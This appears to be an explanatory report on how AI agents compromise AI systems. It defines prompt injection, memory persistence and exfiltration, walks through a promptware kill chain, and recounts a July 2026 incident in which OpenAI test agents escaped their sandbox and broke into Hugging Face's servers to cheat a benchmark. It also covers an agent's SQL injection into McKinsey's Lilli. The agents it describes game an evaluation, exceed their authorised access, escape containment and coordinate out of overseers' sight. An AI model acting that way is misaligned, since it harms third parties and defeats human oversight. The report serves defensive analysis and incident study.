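# Can AI agents compromise other AI systems? Unauthorised access, persistence, exfiltration and disabling

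## What it means to compromise an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, send messages and change files. Businesses use agents to answer mail, check software and search their own documents, and attackers use them to break into computers. An agent that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack itself is a machine actor, whether or not a person set the goal. Its target may be an ordinary web server or another AI system, meaning a model together with its instructions, memory, tools, passwords and the computers it runs on.

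Compromising a system means gaining access to it, or control over it, that its owner did not allow. With ordinary software, it is usually clear when this has happened, because the intruder had to get past some kind of security control. It is harder to tell with an AI agent, because a stranger can sometimes steer one by sending it an email, without breaking into anything. Whether that counts as a compromise depends on what the agent then did and on whose definition is used.

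### The parts of an agent

A small building firm might give its office manager an AI assistant that summarises incoming mail, looks things up in the firm's shared files, drafts and sends replies, and keeps the calendar. The assistant has six parts that an intruder might want to reach.

The model weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, from which the model computes its text. The building firm almost certainly rents its model and never holds the weights. A thief who copies the weights has the model for good and can run it without paying the owner, as MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, points out. An intruder who can alter the weights gains more, because the change affects every assistant that runs on them. For example, MITRE lists further training that makes the model refuse fewer requests.

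The system prompt contains the standing instructions the operator gives the model before any user speaks to it. The building firm's prompt might forbid the assistant to send invoices without asking. An intruder who reads the prompt learns the rules and often which tools the assistant has. An intruder can also rewrite it to set new rules for every later request, and MITRE notes that changing an agent's configuration file affects every other agent that shares it.

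Agent memory consists of notes that the agent stores and reads again in later sessions, such as that the manager likes short replies or that the tiler is called Dave. An intruder who can read the notes learns about the firm, and one who can add a note influences every later session.

An intruder can use the assistant's tools to search the mailbox, open files and send messages, within the limits of what the firm has permitted the assistant to do. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a very similar assistant. The attacker misuses the agent's trusted access to files and outgoing mail without tampering with the software.

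A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a computer who is making a request. Once the intruder has a copy of the mailbox token, they can use the mailbox without the assistant. Developers can store credentials in secure vaults, but according to MITRE they often leave them in the agent's configuration files because it is easier.

The last component is the host computer, which runs the agent's program. Attacking the host is the form of attack on an agent that most resembles any other intrusion. Whoever controls the host can usually read the agent's prompt, memory and keys, and can switch the agent off.

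A developer cannot protect all of this equally. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates the components that must stay secure from untrusted inputs. The components are the model weights, the system prompt, the software that executes tool calls, the store of secrets and the index of private documents. The untrusted inputs include emails, web pages and tool outputs. Agent memory is on neither list, which is a strange omission because the survey includes memory poisoning as a way to plant a backdoor.

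### Prompt injection

Suppose a tile supplier, as a joke, ends a routine email by asking any software that summarises it to finish with a rhyme about cheese. The office manager asks an AI assistant for a summary of the morning's mail, and the summary ends with a rhyme about cheese. This is prompt injection, even though it did no harm, because the assistant treated an outsider's text as an instruction.

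Prompt injection works because the model receives the system prompt, the manager's request and the supplier's email as a single stream of text. Current models cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only process. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits Simon Willison with coining the name in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. The paper argues that the analogy understates the danger. An injected SQL command runs the same way every time, and the damage is mostly confined to the database. A language model may follow an injected instruction one time and ignore it the next, and the damage can extend to anything the agent's tools and permissions allow it to reach.

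The supplier's joke is an indirect injection, in which an outsider plants text in something the agent will read and the victim is the user. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, typing into the chat box. Indirect injection scales far better, since one poisoned web page can affect everyone whose agent opens it. It is also easy to hide, and attackers have used text that matches the background colour and special characters that a model processes but that are invisible on screen.

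Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something it was trained, or told by its operator, to refuse. People often confuse it with prompt injection, but Brodt and colleagues use "injection" for putting the attacker's text into the model's input and "jailbreak" for overcoming a refusal. The cheese rhyme needed no jailbreak, because the model would have written such a rhyme for anybody. Some harmful requests don't need one either, such as a request to forward an attachment, because forwarding attachments is part of the assistant's job.

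### Four harms

Computer security traditionally concerns three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that it works when someone needs it. The standard vocabulary for describing what attackers do is ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups attackers' techniques by goal, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and calls these goals tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version of 13 October 2026 has fifteen tactics for company networks and adds techniques that involve AI.

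ATLAS is the sister catalogue to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), writing for MITRE in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say it exists because conventional models, though still essential, miss some of the paths that AI opens to an attacker. In the July 2026 data, fourteen of the sixteen ATLAS tactics refer back to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one.

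The older vocabulary also fits attackers who use AI. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 onto ATT&CK. Together, the accounts' activity covered all fourteen tactics in the version of ATT&CK that Anthropic used. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the figures do not measure how common each tactic is among attackers in general.

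Four harms matter most for judging whether an AI system has suffered a compromise.

**Unauthorised access** is reading, using or changing part of a system without permission from someone entitled to give it. In ATT&CK, the tactic for gaining entry is called Initial Access. The US government's *National Information Assurance IA Glossary* defines access broadly, as the ability to make use of any resource of an information system. That definition plainly covers a thief who uses a stolen login cookie to read the office manager's past conversations with the assistant. It arguably also covers a stranger who never logs in but makes use of the shared files by sending an email that leads the assistant to search them.

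**Persistence** is control that lasts after the session ends or after the security hole the attacker used is closed. MITRE describes it as access that survives restarts and changed credentials. On an ordinary computer, this generally takes a hidden program or an extra user account. In the email assistant, it can take just one sentence of plain English in the memory, telling it to copy every quotation to a certain address. That note will still be there after the manager changes the password and restarts the machine, and a scanner that looks for malicious programs won't find it. Brodt and colleagues distinguish a weaker form, in which the attacker's text sits in the mailbox and comes back only when a search happens to retrieve that message, whereas a note in memory comes back in every session.

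**Exfiltration** is moving data out of a system to a place its owner does not control. Willison names three conditions that together make it possible in an AI application: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant meets all three by design. The attacker can also hide the transfer inside what MITRE calls a "seemingly legitimate action". Abaev and colleagues describe a sequence in which the agent saves sensitive data to a temporary file and then emails the file, and a rule applied to each step separately would allow both.

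**Disabling** a system means stopping it from working or making it useless for its purpose. ATT&CK's nearest tactic, Impact, is wider and includes manipulating data. An intruder could disable the email assistant by deleting its system prompt or revoking its mailbox token. Text that makes the assistant loop until the firm's budget with the model provider runs out would also disable it. Dehghantanha calls running up the bill in this way "Denial of Cash". An assistant that keeps running but files every customer's message as spam is also disabled for the firm's purposes.

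Unlike exfiltration and disabling, persistence does no damage by itself. Dehghantanha therefore classes it as an enabler of an attack, and data theft and wasted resources as outcomes. If an attacker has planted a note in an agent's memory, the owner no longer controls the agent, even if the owner has not yet lost any files.

### Three grades of evidence

Reports of attacks on AI systems mix events of very different significance. An attempt is an attack that failed. A demonstration is a successful attack that researchers staged on a test copy of a system or in their own account. An incident is unauthorised access to a live system that belongs to someone else. Motive doesn't affect the category, so a well-meaning researcher who enters a company's live system without permission has still caused an incident.

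MITRE's *Updates* (September 2025) introduced MITRE's own scale. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized if a real attacker has used it in a real incident. The two scales measure different things. MITRE grades techniques, so a single real case puts a technique in the top grade, whatever happened in other cases. It has no grade for an attack that failed. In July 2026, MITRE graded the techniques most relevant to the email assistant as follows.

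| Technique in ATLAS | Where it strikes the email assistant | Grade by MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The chat box | Realized |
| Indirect prompt injection | The mail it reads | Demonstrated |
| Poisoning of agent memory | Stored notes | Demonstrated |
| Changing the agent's configuration | System prompt and settings | Demonstrated |
| Taking credentials from the configuration | Keys and tokens | Demonstrated |
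| Making the agent use its tools | Search, files, outgoing mail | Demonstrated |
| Exfiltration through the agent's tools | Outgoing mail | Realized |

The last two rows look inconsistent, since data can hardly leave through a tool that nobody has run. The likely explanation is that MITRE's exfiltration entry also covers malicious tools, which the victim runs during normal work.

### What falls short of compromise

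An unexploited flaw is not a compromise. If the building firm has left its assistant's control panel open to the internet but nobody has got in, the assistant is vulnerable but not compromised. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report what they find, already work by this rule. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) explains that a misconfiguration or a scanner's warning counts for little in their work until someone shows that an attacker could use it and what would follow.

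A user who coaxes a forbidden answer out of their own chatbot hasn't compromised it either. The maker may fairly care that the model produced text it was meant to withhold, but no outsider has reached anyone's data or taken over anyone's system. Brodt and colleagues add that early attacks of this kind had limited security impact because the information was generally available elsewhere. The case is different if the same coaxing makes a shop's chatbot reveal other customers' orders, because the user had no permission to see those records.

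The third exclusion is damage that an agent causes by its own mistake. Suppose that the assistant confuses two addresses and sends the payroll file to a customer. Official usage would often call this a compromise. NIST's *compromise*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency, collects definitions from several government documents, and some of them include unintentional disclosure or loss. Under one of them, it is enough that the disclosure "may have occurred". That definition suits an organisation deciding whether to replace a secret key, since a key that may have leaked is no longer safe to use, but it is a poor test of whether one party can attack another. An error with no outsider behind it is evidence about the agent's reliability and needs a different remedy.

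### Access to resources, or violation of purpose

So far the cases have mostly involved an outsider who reaches something: a file, a key, a note in memory. On the conventional view this is what a compromise consists in. Somebody gained unauthorised access to a resource, or control over it. (The law on hacking has its own notion of access, which *Amazon v. Perplexity* puts to the test.)

The best reason to keep this definition is that other people can check whether a case meets it. A break-in leaves a specific change that investigators can look for, such as an opened file, a new account or a key used from an unfamiliar address. The owner's permissions determine in advance what counts as unauthorised, so nobody has to interpret what the system was for. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want to extend the definition, but they accept most of this. They say that conventional testing produces reproducible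 findings and that AI systems depend on the same servers, accounts and databases as other computer systems.

Their objection starts from a hypothetical assistant in a company's security centre. It reads alerts, judges how serious they are and recommends which ones a human analyst should see. An attacker already in the company's network has no login for the assistant, but can write some of the log entries, file names and web pages it reads. The attacker plants an instruction there for automated systems to treat the related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant follows it, a serious alert drops down the list and nobody responds. The attacker has not stolen a password or run code on the assistant's computer, so on a narrow reading of the conventional definition the assistant has not been compromised, even though it failed to do its job.

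Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore define penetration of an AI system by the behaviour that an adversary brings about. Under their definition, the tester must state what the adversary can and cannot do, and there must be a feasible path from those abilities to the system's behaviour. A learned model must materially shape that behaviour, and the behaviour must violate an operational objective, meaning an outcome that the system is supposed to preserve. For the security assistant, the objective is that nobody closes or downgrades a serious incident without good evidence and an analyst's confirmation. They want testers to fix the failure criteria before the test begins. A single odd summary does not meet these conditions, nor does an error that no adversary caused.

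The proposal also includes repeated trials, because a model's output varies. In the example, the tester first runs the alert without the planted text to confirm that the security assistant handles it correctly, then adds the text and runs the alert many times, recording how often the assistant fails. The assistant is hypothetical, and the paper presents no measurements.

I think the argument for counting behaviour is decisive where an agent acts on its own authority, but doing so has a drawback.

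The behavioural definition depends on someone specifying what the system is for, and an owner who writes the objectives after the event can classify any embarrassing output as a compromise. If a planted message makes the email assistant send a contract to a stranger, the event can count as a compromise under both definitions, since a resource left without permission. If the message only makes the assistant leave a complaint out of the morning summary, the event counts under the behavioural definition, but there is little basis for counting it under the conventional one.

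The definition from Allahbakhsh and colleagues also has a gap. They present conventional penetration as a special case of it, but their formal wording requires induced behaviour. Taken literally, it excludes the theft of model weights, which need not change the model's behaviour and is one of the worst things that can happen to an AI company. The safest practice is to record both which parts of the system the outsider reached and what the outsider made it do. Steering an agent into using its tools or giving up its data counts as a compromise because the owner did not allow that control. Whether a distorted summary with no further effect also counts is open to dispute.

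### The promptware kill chain

Neither definition describes how an attack unfolds. For that, security analysts often use a kill chain, a model that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can ask where they might have stopped it. Brodt and colleagues propose one for what they call promptware, meaning prompts that work like malicious software by exploiting an application's language model. It has seven stages, here applied to the email assistant:

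1. **Initial access.** The attacker's email enters the text that the model is working on. This is the prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation.** A jailbreak gets the model past a refusal. No new user account is involved; the "privilege" is the model's readiness to do what it otherwise would not.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The injected prompt has the model list the files, tools and contacts within reach. In a classic attack this work comes before entry, and the attacker does it.
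4. **Persistence.** The instruction settles in the agent's memory, or in a document that the agent will retrieve again.
5. **Command and control.** The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from a page that the attacker edits, so the attacker can change the goal from day to day. This requires persistence and a connection to the internet.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack goes from the first system to others connected with it, for instance when the assistant's outgoing mail carries the instruction to another firm's assistant.
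7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker gets what the attack was for: stolen files, a fraudulent payment, code running on the host.

Attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as a tool for thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". Their collection of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 supports this, since none reached more than five stages. Nine reached five, thirteen reached four, and fourteen reached two or three. Shorter attacks can still do harm, and several of these ended in stolen data.

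The chains grew longer over time. None of the three cases from 2023 went beyond three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 reached at least four. This trend calls for some caution as evidence about crime, because the collection consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. It therefore reflects what researchers set out to show and what new products allowed them to do.

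Of the later stages of an attack, command and control is the one least often carried out through prompts alone, with two cases. In one, from October 2024, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check pages on the code-sharing site GitHub for new commands. Other attackers used a prompt injection to run code on the host and then installed conventional remote-control software. After that, the attack was an ordinary intrusion that no longer involved the language model.

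The chain also leaves out attacks that don't use prompts. Brodt and colleagues exclude conventional software exploits from promptware, even when the targeted application contains a language model. But an AI agent that breaks into an AI company's servers through a software flaw, and finds the keys and model weights there, has compromised an AI system without injecting a prompt.

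## Hugging Face, July 2026: AI agents inside an AI company's servers

Hugging Face runs a website where people and companies share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into some of the servers behind it. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was measuring how well its models could attack software. They chose to target Hugging Face without being told to by anyone at OpenAI, which makes them machine actors in the full sense. They held parts of Hugging Face's internal network from a Saturday until the following Monday.

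Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were involved. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Although the event grew out of a test, it was an incident rather than a demonstration.

### From one dataset to several clusters

The agents got out of OpenAI's closed test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that let them install software packages.

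Hugging Face lets users upload datasets and shows their first rows on request. To show these rows, a program called a worker opens the uploaded file on one of the company's machines. Files from strangers therefore constantly enter the production system, and Hugging Face says this data-processing pipeline is where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

On 10 July an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a dataset that gave the location of its data as a file on the worker's own machine. When the worker fetched the first rows, it returned its own settings, including keys to Hugging Face's production systems. The agent first ran code on the worker that afternoon, using a dataset whose configuration contained a template, a kind of placeholder that software fills in automatically. The worker executed the commands hidden in the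 template.

The notice of 16 July described both routes as ways of running code. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, describes one of them as allowing only file reading (quoted at length in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The difference matters for defending similar pipelines, because blocking uploaded code would not have stopped the theft of the keys.

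OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 workers, according to its technical report. One agent wrote a small script to control them. Every five seconds, the script fetched a list of commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's website, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so the agents never had to contact the workers directly.

A worker runs in a sealed compartment on a machine, and the machine belongs to a cluster, a group of machines that one piece of software manages. On the Saturday evening, an agent used a worker's own credentials to escape the worker's compartment and take full control of the machine. From there, the agents collected temporary cloud credentials, which the cloud provider issues to each machine, and the secrets that the cluster stores for its programs.

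One of those secrets, the credential for a connector that links Hugging Face's clusters, gave the agents much wider access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary of the reconstruction, reports that a configuration error had given the connector's account full administrator rights on several clusters. OpenAI describes the access through this credential as administrator-equivalent but limited to reading an inventory. However, OpenAI agrees that the agents could make changes by the next morning, when they started a privileged program in another connected cluster. In under 13 hours, they had gone from running code in a single worker to administrator or machine-level control across several clusters.

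On the Sunday, the agents used a stolen key to join the company's VPN, the private network through which staff reach internal systems. According to noze, 181 devices were enrolled in that network. The agents then listed and copied source code, and on the Monday Hugging Face's security team cut them off.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and noze gives the total for each day.

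| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through the clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network, stolen credentials, source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping a foothold, tidying up |

The total includes actions that were not attacks on Hugging Face. More than a quarter date from the first two days, before the agents had obtained secrets from any Hugging Face worker. The company says the agents were inside its servers for roughly two and a half days, in a passage reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That fits OpenAI's log, in which the agents first obtained a worker's settings at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a little under 58 hours before the last recorded action.

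Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions also failed. The agents wrote the same tool several times and guessed filenames that a directory listing would have shown them. Working this way would be impractical for a human intruder, but the agents lost very little when an attempt failed, and enough attempts succeeded.

### What the agents read, took, kept and broke

The agents undoubtedly gained unauthorised access, but its extent took weeks to emerge. The July notice mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's report in August listed keys to the VPN, several cloud environments, the code repositories and the company's messaging platform, along with production database passwords and dozens of keys for other firms' services. According to noze, the agents also read the internal database behind the dataset service but never wrote to it.

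The agents opened far less of the data that customers had stored. Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two benchmarks that test hacking ability. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches on the dataset service.

Network records rule out a bulk copy of the database, but the agents did download four private code repositories. They also used a forged access token to copy a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account, first to a rented machine and later to OpenAI's research environment. They encrypted a smaller benchmark archive, split it into five parts and posted them in a public Hugging Face dataset.

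That last method does not quite fit the usual idea of exfiltration, because data in a public dataset on Hugging Face's website is still on Hugging Face's computers. But the company has lost control of the data, because anybody can download it. At least one outsider, the security firm HiddenLayer, did so. Its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public repositories that the firm's monitoring picked up during the attack. HiddenLayer listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including stolen files and the agents' own tools. The contents included a cloud credential that worked for about six hours and a database credential with no expiry date.

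Taking down the repositories could not cut off all access to their files, because Hugging Face had sent them to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and researchers who subscribe to it can still obtain them. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party and did not publish them.

The agents also had several forms of persistence. According to noze, they ran programs that restarted themselves on eleven machines. They also enrolled one of the machines they controlled in the VPN. Their most durable foothold was probably a stolen signing key, which let them make valid access tokens. Closing the hole in the dataset service would not have shut out someone with that key.

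Hugging Face removed the footholds by closing both dataset routes, rebuilding the machines and replacing the affected credentials. It then began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. No published account describes the agents getting back in. Stolen credentials are harder to clear up than infected machines because the defender must know which ones the intruder copied. On 20 July, a week after the agents lost access, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

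Nobody reports that the agents disabled anything at Hugging Face. The company apologised for "any disruption" without saying what it was, and it may have come from rebuilding machines. The agents presumably had enough control to stop some services, but there is no sign that they tried. They did cause an outage at OpenAI, where heavy agent activity brought down the package service on 4 July, several days before the attack on Hugging Face.

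Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, public datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It also compared its published software packages and container images with their expected digital fingerprints, and they matched.

Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, according to noze. But OpenAI later reported that on 13 July an agent modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal to change its code and triggered the automatic tests that run on such proposals. The tests then sent a signal out over the network. The proposal was closed and the branch deleted before any of it reached production. The two statements are compatible if Hugging Face meant that nothing unauthorised remained, but it would be too strong to call the private code untouched.

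### Why the agents went there

Both companies say that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI had set them ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Hugging Face concluded from its own records that the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

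Some of the tasks may have been impossible, as 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had found a way to leave messages in the package service.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a rather different motive. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

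Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. It warns that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The stolen files give METR's reading some support. HiddenLayer recovered five files that an earlier AI agent had left behind after a security evaluation. They included the verifier's feedback, the agent's private strategy notes and a transcript of its session. The feedback would be more useful to somebody trying to understand the marking than to somebody who only wanted the answer. HiddenLayer declines to determine the motive from the files.

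OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, accepts that worry about the scorer led many agents to continue. The agents had read about the check in the benchmark's public paper, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it, so breaking into another company did not improve their scores.

Some of the agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still treated the solution as its goal. Another wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" and stayed out. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the American hacking statute, which raises the separate question of who is legally responsible for a break-in that no person ordered.

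The harm at Hugging Face is the same whatever the agents' motive, but the motive matters when judging what they left alone. They were looking for material about a benchmark, and altering public models would not have helped them, so the fact that those models survived intact is weak evidence that the models were well protected. HiddenLayer found tools that went well beyond the test, including a full inventory of the cloud account, a search through stored copies of hard drives and an attempt to get into a database. An intruder with worse intentions would have wanted much the same tools.

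### Whether an AI system was compromised

The attacker was certainly an AI, but it is less clear that the target was, since most of the systems the agents entered could have belonged to any large web company. These included workers that read files, clusters, a VPN, a code store and a messaging platform. Much of the coverage has nevertheless treated the episode as AI attacking AI.

There is a strong case against calling this a compromise of an AI system. No account describes the agents copying or changing a model's weights. They did not have to persuade a model at Hugging Face to do anything, and they could have exploited the same flaws just as well at a company outside AI that processed uploaded files in the same way. noze judged three ordinary misconfigurations to be the decisive weaknesses: the connector with too many rights, a signing key readable among the cluster's secrets, and a valid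 VPN key left where a program could reach it. The attack also falls outside the behavioural definition from Allahbakhsh and colleagues, because it did not depend on how any model behaved.

The simplest opposing argument is that Hugging Face's servers are part of the AI supply chain. Developers download models from its site and train new ones on its datasets, so an unnoticed change there could spread to many other AI systems. Hugging Face looked for such changes and found none. The argument therefore doesn't describe what happened in July, but it is a good reason to worry about the next intrusion.

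Counting every computer at an AI company as an AI system would also stretch the term too far, since it would include the one that runs the payroll. It makes more sense to treat a server as part of an AI system if a model runs on it, if it holds the model's instructions, memory or keys, or if changing it would change what the model does. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the dataset workers met that test.

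One part of Hugging Face's network did meet it, though neither company has drawn attention to this. Hugging Face's *Building Moon Bot* (24 June 2026) describes an AI agent that the company's staff use through Slack. Moon Bot searches logs and databases, answers questions about the company's code and proposes changes to it. It keeps its memory in a private storage area called moon-bot-memory, which holds the full record of every conversation, including what the agent's tools returned, and a searchable log of its last 200 interactions.

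According to OpenAI's table of events, the agents used a stolen token to access the "moon-bot-memory" storage bucket at 17:06 UTC on 12 July. Early the next morning they obtained Moon Bot's source code, including its whole history, and some encrypted Moon Bot data. The code probably included part of the system prompt, since the instructions for each of Moon Bot's tools are text files that the program inserts into the prompt.

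Judging by the name, the two documents probably describe the same storage area. If so, an AI system was accessed without authorisation, and its code left the network. OpenAI does not say how much of the memory its agents read.

Moon Bot loads old conversations from this storage area when somebody resumes one, so an intruder who could write there could have planted a false memory. None of the accounts mentions an altered memory or strange behaviour by Moon Bot, and OpenAI does not say whether the stolen token allowed writing.

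Hugging Face had security measures in place for cases where somebody misleads Moon Bot or misuses its tools. The agent's commands run under restricted accounts, most of its keys stay in a separate process, and staff can reach only the data that their jobs allow. These measures give little protection to a memory store that an intruder can open from outside with a platform token. Access to the AI system in this case came through ordinary infrastructure and did not involve prompt injection.

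A second possible case occurred at OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that supported the virtual machines in which OpenAI's agents work. Those machines are part of an AI system, and OpenAI had not authorised the access. But the agents were OpenAI's own and already running inside its research environment, so this was a failure to contain them, which needs different remedies from a compromise by an outsider.

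Two other disclosures describe attacks by AI models, which are easily confused with attacks on AI systems. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the same month, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, extended into the real world. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a genuine software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

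In these cases, AI agents attacked targets that were not AI systems. This is good evidence that agents under test can attack real outsiders, but it doesn't show whether an AI system's memory, instructions or weights are easy to reach. Even in the much larger intrusion at Hugging Face, the only evidence on that question is the entries about Moon Bot.

### How the defenders used AI, and which models refused

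Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts when the attack began, and it credits this system with connecting the signals that exposed the intrusion. But according to noze's summary of the later reconstruction, several layers of the company's defences had produced warnings, and nothing raised their priority or connected them while the attack was escalating. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

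OpenAI was slower, even though one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI also had a system that uses a model to read agents' reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

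After the attack, Hugging Face had its own platform's logs and some of the attacking agents' logs, which it had recovered from the outside machine they used as a base. The record contained more than 17,000 events, too many for people to reasonably read by hand, so the company used AI agents to analyse it. They put the events in order, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, and that the usual methods would have taken days.

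The attackers had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. According to noze, a plain scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the key used to scramble it. A company that relied on the plain scan would have left most of the stolen secrets in use.

Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading commercial models, which it accessed over the internet. To analyse an attack, a model has to read real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained this material, as they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

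The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, where no outside provider could block the requests. This also kept the attackers' data, including live credentials, inside the company.

For a time, the refusals made it harder for Hugging Face to get attack code explained, while the intruding agents had no such limits on writing it. OpenAI had deliberately made its models less likely to refuse in order to measure the most they could do. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It did not conclude that providers should drop their filters.

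A provider can also make exceptions for users it has vetted. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to help the company defend itself with OpenAI's models.

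## McKinsey's Lilli, February 2026: an AI agent reaches a chatbot's instructions

Lilli is a chatbot that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff of more than 40,000. Consultants use it to search the firm's past research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent belonging to CodeWall, a London start-up that tests companies' security, got into the database behind Lilli. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could read and write the whole database within two hours. The agent came in through ordinary web software, as in the Hugging Face case, but this database also held the chatbot's system prompts, so there is little doubt that the target was an AI system.

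CodeWall says the agent itself suggested McKinsey as a target. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had first asked a model to find high-profile organisations that publish rules for outside security researchers. People at CodeWall then decided to go ahead. After that the agent worked alone, at a cost of about $20 in model fees.

### An old flaw in an unusual place

The agent first found the documentation for Lilli's API, the set of web addresses that other programs use to send it requests. The documentation listed more than 200 addresses, 22 of which accepted requests without a login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database.

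That address was open to SQL injection, an attack known since the 1990s in which a user's text runs as a database command. The standard defence is to send the user's text separately from the command, marked as data. Lilli's developers did this for the content of each search but not for its label. If a request had the label "query" and the content "steel prices in Brazil", for example, the program would send the content separately but paste the label straight into the command. Anyone who replaced the label with part of a database command could therefore change what the database did.

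D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that the standard defence protects values but not the names of tables and columns, so developers have to check names separately, for instance against a fixed list. CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners and ZAP, a popular free scanner that CodeWall tried, both missed the flaw. The agent spotted it because the database's error messages repeated the agent's labels word for word. It sent fifteen trial requests, learning more about the command from each error, until live data came back, and wrote "WOW!" in its reasoning when it saw the first real employee identifier.

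The agent then found that part of Lilli returned a record to anyone who supplied its identifier, without checking whether they were entitled to see it. The agent combined this flaw with the first to read individual employees' search histories.

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers this chain of flaws plausible but questions the speed. Getting data out through blind SQL injection is usually slow, and CodeWall doesn't explain how fifteen trial requests led to full control of a production database. It published none of the requests, so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

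### What the agent read and what it changed

CodeWall gives these figures for what its agent found.

| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| AI assistants set up within Lilli | 384,000 |
| Workspaces | 94,000 |
| Passages from McKinsey documents that Lilli searches for its answers | 3.68 million |
| System prompts and model configurations | 95, across 12 types of model |

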